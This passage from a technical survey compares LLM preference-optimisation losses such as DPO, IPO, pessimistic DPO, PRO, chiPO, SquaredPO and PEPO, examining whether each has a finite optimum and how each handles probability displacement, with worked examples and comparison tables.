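Other work finds larger differences when labels are noisy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that DPO, IPO and two other methods differ substantially in robustness. In the film-review test by Chowdhury and colleagues, IPO's score fell from 0.85 after 200 steps to 0.82 after 1,000. DPO's score was higher at both points (0.93 and 0.88) but less steady, dropping to 0.72 in between.

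Some implementations of IPO also add log-probabilities over the tokens of a response while others average them, which can change the target by a factor of hundreds. In the notation of Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO uses the average and DPO uses the sum. With averages, a target of 5 nats applies to each token, which for two 400-token responses amounts to 2,000 nats in total. Anyone who copies a value of β from a paper should check whether the code adds or averages log-probabilities.

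A search over β and learning rates evaluates each method at its best setting, where DPO training stops before drift does much harm. IPO's bounded gap matters more when a run goes on too long. A team therefore has little to gain from switching to IPO if it can evaluate many checkpoints, but has a better reason to switch if it must fix the run length in advance.

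## Adding a penalty that keeps probabilities away from zero

A penalty creates a finite optimum only if, near the boundary, it rises faster than the loss falls. The DPO loss can't fall below 0, so any penalty that goes to infinity at the boundary is enough. A loss with no lower bound, such as robust DPO's, needs a steeper penalty. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the robust DPO loss eventually falls by 0.0125 for every nat of log-probability the rejected response loses, so the penalty has to rise by more than 0.0125 per nat.

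### Forward and reverse KL

The forward KL divergence passes this test. It contains the term π_ref(y) log(1/π(y)) for every response y, and this term goes to infinity as π(y) goes to 0. The matching term in the reverse divergence, π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), goes to 0 instead, so the total stays finite.

Consider two responses with probability 0.5 each under the reference model, and let p be the policy's probability of the rejected one. For small p,

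DPO loss ≈ p^β

reverse KL divergence ≈ log 2 − p log(1/p)

If the penalty has weight λ, raising p slightly above 0 adds p^β to the loss and reduces the penalty by λp log(1/p). For β below 1, p^β is much larger than p log(1/p) when p is small. At β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, for example, p^β is 0.25 and p log(1/p) is 0.000014. The total therefore rises as p moves away from 0, so p = 0 remains at least a local minimum however large λ is. For β of 1 or above, p log(1/p) is the larger term when p is small, and a finite optimum exists.

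The same penalty does give reinforcement learning a finite optimum, because removing a bad response with probability p raises the average reward by only p times the reward gap. That gain is smaller than p log(1/p) once p is small enough.

The table shows where the two penalties put the log-ratio gap when β is 0.1.

| Penalty weight | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No finite minimum | 29 nats |
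| 0.1 | No finite minimum | 2.7 nats |
| 0.5 | Local minimum at 0.41 nats, but the gap grows forever once it passes 3.8 | 0.40 nats |
| 1 | Local minimum at 0.20 nats, but the gap grows forever once it passes 4.8 | 0.20 nats |

At a weight of 0.5, the total is lower at the boundary (0.35) than at the local minimum (0.68), so the reverse penalty protects a run only if no large step moves it past 3.8 nats.

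The forward divergence also keeps responses that nobody compared at their reference probabilities, provided each response has its own logit. The divergence's gradient on such a response's logit is proportional to π(y) − π_ref(y), and the DPO loss has no gradient there, so the two probabilities must be equal at the optimum. For example, if A, B and C start out equally likely and the only data is one vote for A over B, setting β and the penalty weight both to 0.1 gives them optimal probabilities of 66.6%, 0.06% and 33.3%.

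For long responses, however, this optimum is very far away. The forward divergence weights each response by its reference probability, which might be exp(−100). At β = 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.01, the loss and the penalty then balance only at a gap of about 1,020 nats. Such a weak pull would have no noticeable effect on an ordinary run, so in practice a forward KL penalty has to work through shared parameters, by limiting changes to the responses the reference model typically produces.

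### Likelihood terms on the preferred response

A common remedy for displacement adds −λ log π(w) to the DPO loss, which is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. This term grows without limit as π(w) goes to 0, so it stops the preferred response from disappearing. But like any fine-tuning loss on a single answer, it keeps falling until π(w) reaches 1, so the sum approaches its infimum only as the probability of every other response goes to 0. The added term therefore determines the limiting distribution, which the DPO loss alone leaves undetermined, but that limit is still on the boundary.

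That outcome is good only if the preferred response is worth copying. In the experiment by Im and colleagues, adding a term of this kind sharply lowered the Llama model's win rate.

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Smaug*, is more selective. It subtracts a penalty from the margin only while the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

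m − βλ · max(0, log(π_ref(w)/π(w)))

In the Pythia-410M run, the log-probability of the preferred response fell by an average of 11.90 nats and that of the rejected response by 26.35. A pair with these changes has a DPO loss of 0.21 at β = 0.1. With λ = 5, the penalty lowers the margin to −4.5 and raises the loss to 4.5, so training strongly pushes the preferred response's probability back up. Once that probability returns to its starting value, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO again. Lowering the rejected response's probability then always reduces the loss further.

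### Pessimistic DPO

Pessimistic DPO adds a forward KL penalty of weight γ to the DPO loss. Fisch and colleagues justify it with a worst-case argument. Many reward functions fit the comparisons almost equally well, because the loss barely changes once the margins are large. Among the policies these reward functions imply, the one with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference model has the best worst-case improvement over that model. The penalty therefore selects finite rewards over infinite ones that fit only slightly better.

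Their Proposition 5 gives the optimum for a simplified version. It applies the penalty to the two responses in the pair, as −(β/α)(log π(w) + log π(l)), and holds π(w) fixed. The slope with respect to log π(l) is then zero when σ(−m) = 1/α, so for α above 1 the optimal log-ratio gap is

log(α − 1)/β

At β = 0.1, the gap is 22 nats for α = 10 and 46 nats for α = 100. The gap is 0 at α = 2, and for smaller α the optimum favours the rejected response. Label smoothing with ε = 1/α gives exactly the same gap.

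Fisch and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications, which limit what the proposition shows. If all the probabilities can change together and the penalty covers only the two recorded responses, moving probability to them from any other response lowers the total loss. The probability of every unseen response then tends to 0, as in supervised fine-tuning, and the proposition's finite optimum describes only the gap within the pair. The full forward divergence avoids this, but it pulls only weakly on individual long responses, as described above.

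They estimated the penalty from the reference model's own samples because this gave slightly better results in early tests. The recorded responses still lost less probability than under plain DPO, even though the penalty was not applied to them directly. The KL divergence also grew more slowly. They raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, but a constant value worked about as well in later tests of the ensemble version.

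Pessimistic DPO also avoids most of the shrinking that occurs under IPO in consistent chains of comparisons. With three responses, adding a third vote that agreed with the first two hardly changed the pessimistic DPO solution at any tested value of β (1 to 30) or α (5 to 1,000). One reason is that beyond the optimal gap, its loss rises only about linearly, while IPO's rises with the square of the excess.

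### The two halves of the DPO loss

Guo and colleagues trace the missing optimum to a regulariser that DPO already contains but applies to too few responses. For one pair, the loss splits exactly into

log(1 + exp(−m)) = log 2 − m/2 + log cosh(m/2)

The term −m/2 is the optimiser. It depends on the annotator's label and falls without limit as m grows. The last term is the regulariser, which is the same whichever response the annotator chose. It equals the forward KL divergence from a fair coin to the model's predicted preference, so it is zero at m = 0 and rises as m moves away from zero in either direction.

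| Margin | Optimiser | Regulariser | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.434 | 0.127 |
| 10 | −5 | 4.307 | 0.000045 |

As the margin grows, the regulariser's slope approaches ½ but never reaches it, while the optimiser's slope is always −½. The DPO loss therefore only just fails the boundary test. Multiplying the regulariser by any α above 1 gives the loss a finite minimum, at a margin of log((α + 1)/(α − 1)), which is 2.2 for α = 1.25.

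A larger multiplier fixes the gap but not the common shift of both log-probabilities. In theory, fixing the shift requires the complete regulariser, which compares every possible response with every other. DPO estimates this regulariser from the labelled pair alone. Guo and colleagues prove that if the complete version has an optimum, the probabilities of all unlabelled and tied responses at that optimum have the same ratio, C, to their reference probabilities. The ratio is higher for responses that won more than half of their comparisons and lower for those that won less than half.

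### Pooling the unseen responses

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) pools the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response" H. The probability of H is 1 minus the sum of the labelled responses' probabilities. DPO already computes those, so H adds negligible computation. At the optimum, each labelled response has the same probability as under the complete regulariser, and so does the pool as a whole.

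Guo and colleagues weight each response in the regulariser, giving a share η of the total weight to the labelled responses and the remaining 1 − η to the others. They prove that an optimum exists whenever α ≥ 1/η². The proof follows the boundary test. If no optimum existed, some sequence of policies would approach the boundary with an ever lower loss. This cannot happen because the regulariser outgrows the optimiser there.

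With one pair per prompt, they choose η = 2/3, which weights all three comparisons among w, l and H equally. The theorem's condition is then α ≥ 2.25, which is sufficient but not necessary. Comparing the slopes at infinity for one pair shows that any α above 1.125 is enough.

At α = 2.25, PRO becomes ordinary DPO with extra votes. The recorded vote for w over l stays, and w and l are each compared with H, with half a vote going to each side. The comparison graph is then strongly connected, because the recorded vote gives an arrow from w to l and the half-votes give a path back from l through H to w. By Ford's condition, finite best-fitting rewards exist.

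The optimum follows from matching expected wins to actual wins. By symmetry, the rewards of w, H and l are t, 0 and −t. The preferred response has one and a half wins in two comparisons, so

σ(2t) + σ(t) = 1.5

which gives t ≈ 0.76 and a margin of 1.51. At β = 0.1, the preferred response ends up about 7.6 nats more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one about 7.6 nats less likely, if both are rare to begin with. Unlike IPO or label smoothing, PRO sets both changes and not only their difference.

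One remaining weakness is that PRO does not control how probability moves within the pool, so a bad response in the pool can become common. Guo and colleagues consider this minor because the pool's total probability is fixed and most of its members start out extremely unlikely. But for long responses, the pool includes nearly everything the model will actually write, so the fixed total is close to 1 and barely limits how likely any single response can become.

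The second weakness is in the implementation. Guo and colleagues set the pool's reward to exactly 0 in all the reported experiments, because the pool's probability is so close to 1 that its log-ratio is almost zero. This makes no noticeable difference for long responses. But a one-word answer that starts at 10% can gain only 2.3 nats before its probability reaches 1, and it would need 7.6. With the pool's reward fixed at 0, there is no penalty when the pool's probability falls to zero, so the finite optimum disappears. For training on short answers, it is therefore better to compute the pool's reward than to fix it at 0.

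### PRO in experiments

The optimiser needs only a score for each response, so PRO also accepts ratings of single responses. Guo and colleagues tested one version for pairs (PRO-P) and one for good-or-bad labels (PRO-B). They compared both versions with DPO, and with two earlier methods that score responses separately, KTO and NCA.

They first trained the 2023 model Pythia-6.9B for one epoch on Anthropic's human comparisons at β = 0.1. Under DPO, answers became much longer and the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell substantially. Under KTO, the average answer length rose from 114 to 236 and the win rate fell by 6.6%. Under both versions of PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values.

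They then trained a supervised version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over the same range of β:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| PRO-P | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| PRO-B | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1 | 59.8 |

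IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ARC consists of science questions. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 is about two points, close to the sampling error of a test with 805 prompts. The ten-point gain on IFEval is harder to explain by chance. As the theory predicts, the log-ratios of the preferred responses rose and then steadily declined under DPO, but stayed positive under PRO.

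The clearest evidence for the boundary test comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the responses labelled good. PRO-B then won only 5.6% of comparisons and KTO 22.6%, and both models wrote repetitive, meaningless text. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 didn't help, but raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 lifted PRO-B's win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it had reached on the full dataset. β determines how soon the regulariser reaches its maximum slope relative to the optimiser's, but α determines that maximum, so if α is too low, the regulariser can't outweigh a strong optimiser at any β.

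### χPO and responses the data do not cover

A finite optimum can still be a bad policy if the data say too little about some responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence penalises such responses too weakly. Their method, χPO, uses the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref itself instead of its logarithm. The χ² divergence alone can set probabilities to exactly 0, which breaks the DPO derivation, so they add the KL divergence to it. In the margin, this replaces log z with

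z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y)

The extra z makes large increases in probability raise the margin much more. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. DPO then reaches a margin of 2 when the preferred response is 485 million times as likely as under the reference model, while χPO reaches it when the response is 18 times as likely.

If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under χPO's penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. Under the KL penalty, the limit is about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

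Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 5%, 5% and 40%, and their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. In a small dataset, B and C may never appear. A reward function that swaps their rewards then fits the data equally well. Suppose training happens to choose the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the resulting policies are:

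| | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| True average reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO assigns 94% probability to a worthless response that no annotator saw, and every response in the data becomes less likely. This is also displacement, but here it is caused by wrong extrapolation rather than an infinite margin.

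The general theorem bounds how far the trained policy's average reward can fall below that of any other policy π*. The shortfall is at most proportional to √(C*/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C* is the average of π*/π_ref over π*'s responses. C* is 2 for a policy that always answers A and 20 for one that always answers B. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover π* alone, while the corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The theorem assumes that the responses come from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model class contains the ideal policy. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

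Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO with a supervised term on the reference model's samples lacks this guarantee for general model classes. That term equals the forward KL divergence up to a constant, so the result applies to pessimistic DPO. A penalty can therefore pass the boundary test without protecting the policy from errors on unseen responses.

χPO itself does not pass the growing-margin test, because its margin still contains log z. The finite optimum comes from a separate step, which clips the margin at twice the assumed maximum reward. With a maximum reward of 1, the loss is flat from a margin of 2, so χPO has a range of equally good solutions and stops training on a pair there.

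### Divergences that resist displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* asks which divergences could replace KL in DPO. An f-divergence averages f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses, and KL corresponds to f(t) = t log t. The paper derives two conditions:

- The slope of f must go to minus infinity as t goes to 0. This keeps the optimal policy for a finite reward away from the boundary, so that the DPO derivation works.
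- The minimum of f must lie at t = 1 or above. Otherwise, the loss is compatible with displacement.

The second condition rests on an ambiguity in DPO. Its loss can be derived with a penalty that covers all responses or with one that covers only the responses in the data. Suppose f(t) has its minimum at t = c, where c is at most 1, and for every response in the data some unseen response has a reward at least as high. With the second penalty, the optimal policy then gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability. For KL, c is 1/e, so the log-probability of each preferred response falls at least 1 nat below its reference value. *C2-DPO* had already proved a similar result for KL alone.

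Earlier work required f to be convex, but neither condition does. The paper uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1 and leads to a loss called SquaredPO. SquaredPO replaces log z in the DPO margin with (log z)/z. This works like a β that rises as a response becomes less likely.

Like the earlier f-DPO losses, SquaredPO has no finite optimum on a one-sided label, but its loss flattens after far smaller changes. The preferred response contributes most to the margin when it is e times as likely as at the start, and any further rise increases the loss. At β = 0.1, a margin of 10 requires the rejected response to fall by only 3.4 nats, whereas DPO requires a gap of 100 nats. The probabilities therefore drift much more slowly.

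The second condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not sufficient. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's by 6, the SquaredPO margin at β = 0.1 is 168 and the loss is nearly zero. SquaredPO protects against displacement because training stops pushing the probabilities early, not because the loss penalises this outcome. In the paper's tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs. SquaredPO led to less displacement and less over-optimisation than DPO, with comparable scores on standard benchmarks.

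### Constraints, explicit objectives and ensembles

*C2-DPO* adds constraints that limit how much probability training can move away from a pair, and it reports better results than plain DPO on several models. If the constraint fixes the sum of the two probabilities, the rejected response can still go to 0 while the preferred one takes over its share. If it fixes the sum of the two log-probabilities, the preferred response gains half the gap and the rejected one loses half, so the gap stops growing when the preferred response reaches probability 1. For a preferred response that starts at exp(−20), that happens at a gap of 40 nats. Both limits lie on the boundary, where a probability is 0 or 1, so these constraints improve where training leads but don't create a finite optimum.

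EXPO, the method in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, combines two terms directly instead of deriving its loss from a reward as DPO does. One term fits the policy's own preferences to the data, and the other keeps the policy near the reference model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves that this loss meets requirements that DPO and related losses do not. One requirement is that as the second term's weight goes to 0, the policy approaches human preference rates instead of a single favourite answer. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the policy's odds of A over B should approach four to one. DPO with a uniform reference model gives odds of 4^(1/β), which is about a million to one at β = 0.1.

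Whether such an objective has a finite optimum on a unanimous label depends on the second term. With two equally likely responses and a forward KL penalty of weight λ, the preferred response ends at a probability of

(2 + λ)/(2 + 2λ)

This is 95% at λ = 0.1 and 75% at λ = 1. A reverse KL penalty would also give a finite optimum here, since the preference term then behaves like DPO with β = 1.

Barla and colleagues address unreliable extrapolation with an ensemble method called PEPO. It trains several policies with a DPO-like loss on separate parts of the data, then combines them pessimistically, so that a response becomes likely only if all the policies make it likely. For a model with a separate parameter for each response, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that, like χPO's, depends only on how well the data cover the policy being matched. PEPO can be used without knowing which model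 produced the responses, which helps with public datasets that mix answers from many systems.

PEPO has a finite optimum because its policies are bounded, as in the theory of robust DPO. The bounds therefore determine how far each policy moves on a one-sided label. The ensemble adds protection where the policies disagree, but it can't correct an error that all parts of the data share.

### Choosing a remedy

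The table groups the remedies by what they change for a pair with a one-sided label. "Better destination" means the loss still has no finite optimum, but its limit is less harmful or better defined.

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or fewer steps | Slower drift only | The result depends on the schedule |
| Importance weights that shrink with displacement | Slower drift only | Some pairs may remain unlearned |
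| Reverse KL penalty, β below 1 | Slower drift, or a local minimum that a large step can leave | Fresh samples from the policy during training |
| SquaredPO | Slower drift only | A nonconvex loss with very steep slopes at low probabilities |
| Supervised term on preferred responses | Better destination only | Pushes the policy to copy them |
| DPO-Positive | Better destination only | One more weight to tune |
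| C2-DPO | Better destination only | Also restricts harmless displacement |
| Label smoothing, IPO, reward distillation | Finite optimum for the gap only | A noise rate, a target or a reward model to choose |
| χPO with clipping | Finite optimum, but many ties | An assumed maximum reward |
| Forward KL penalty, including pessimistic DPO | Finite optimum | Samples from the reference model, and little direct pull on long responses |
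| EXPO with forward KL | Finite optimum | The same samples, and no direct link to a reward |
| PRO | Finite optimum for labelled responses and the pool's total | No control within the pool |
| PEPO | Finite optimum set by the bounds | Several policies to train and combine |
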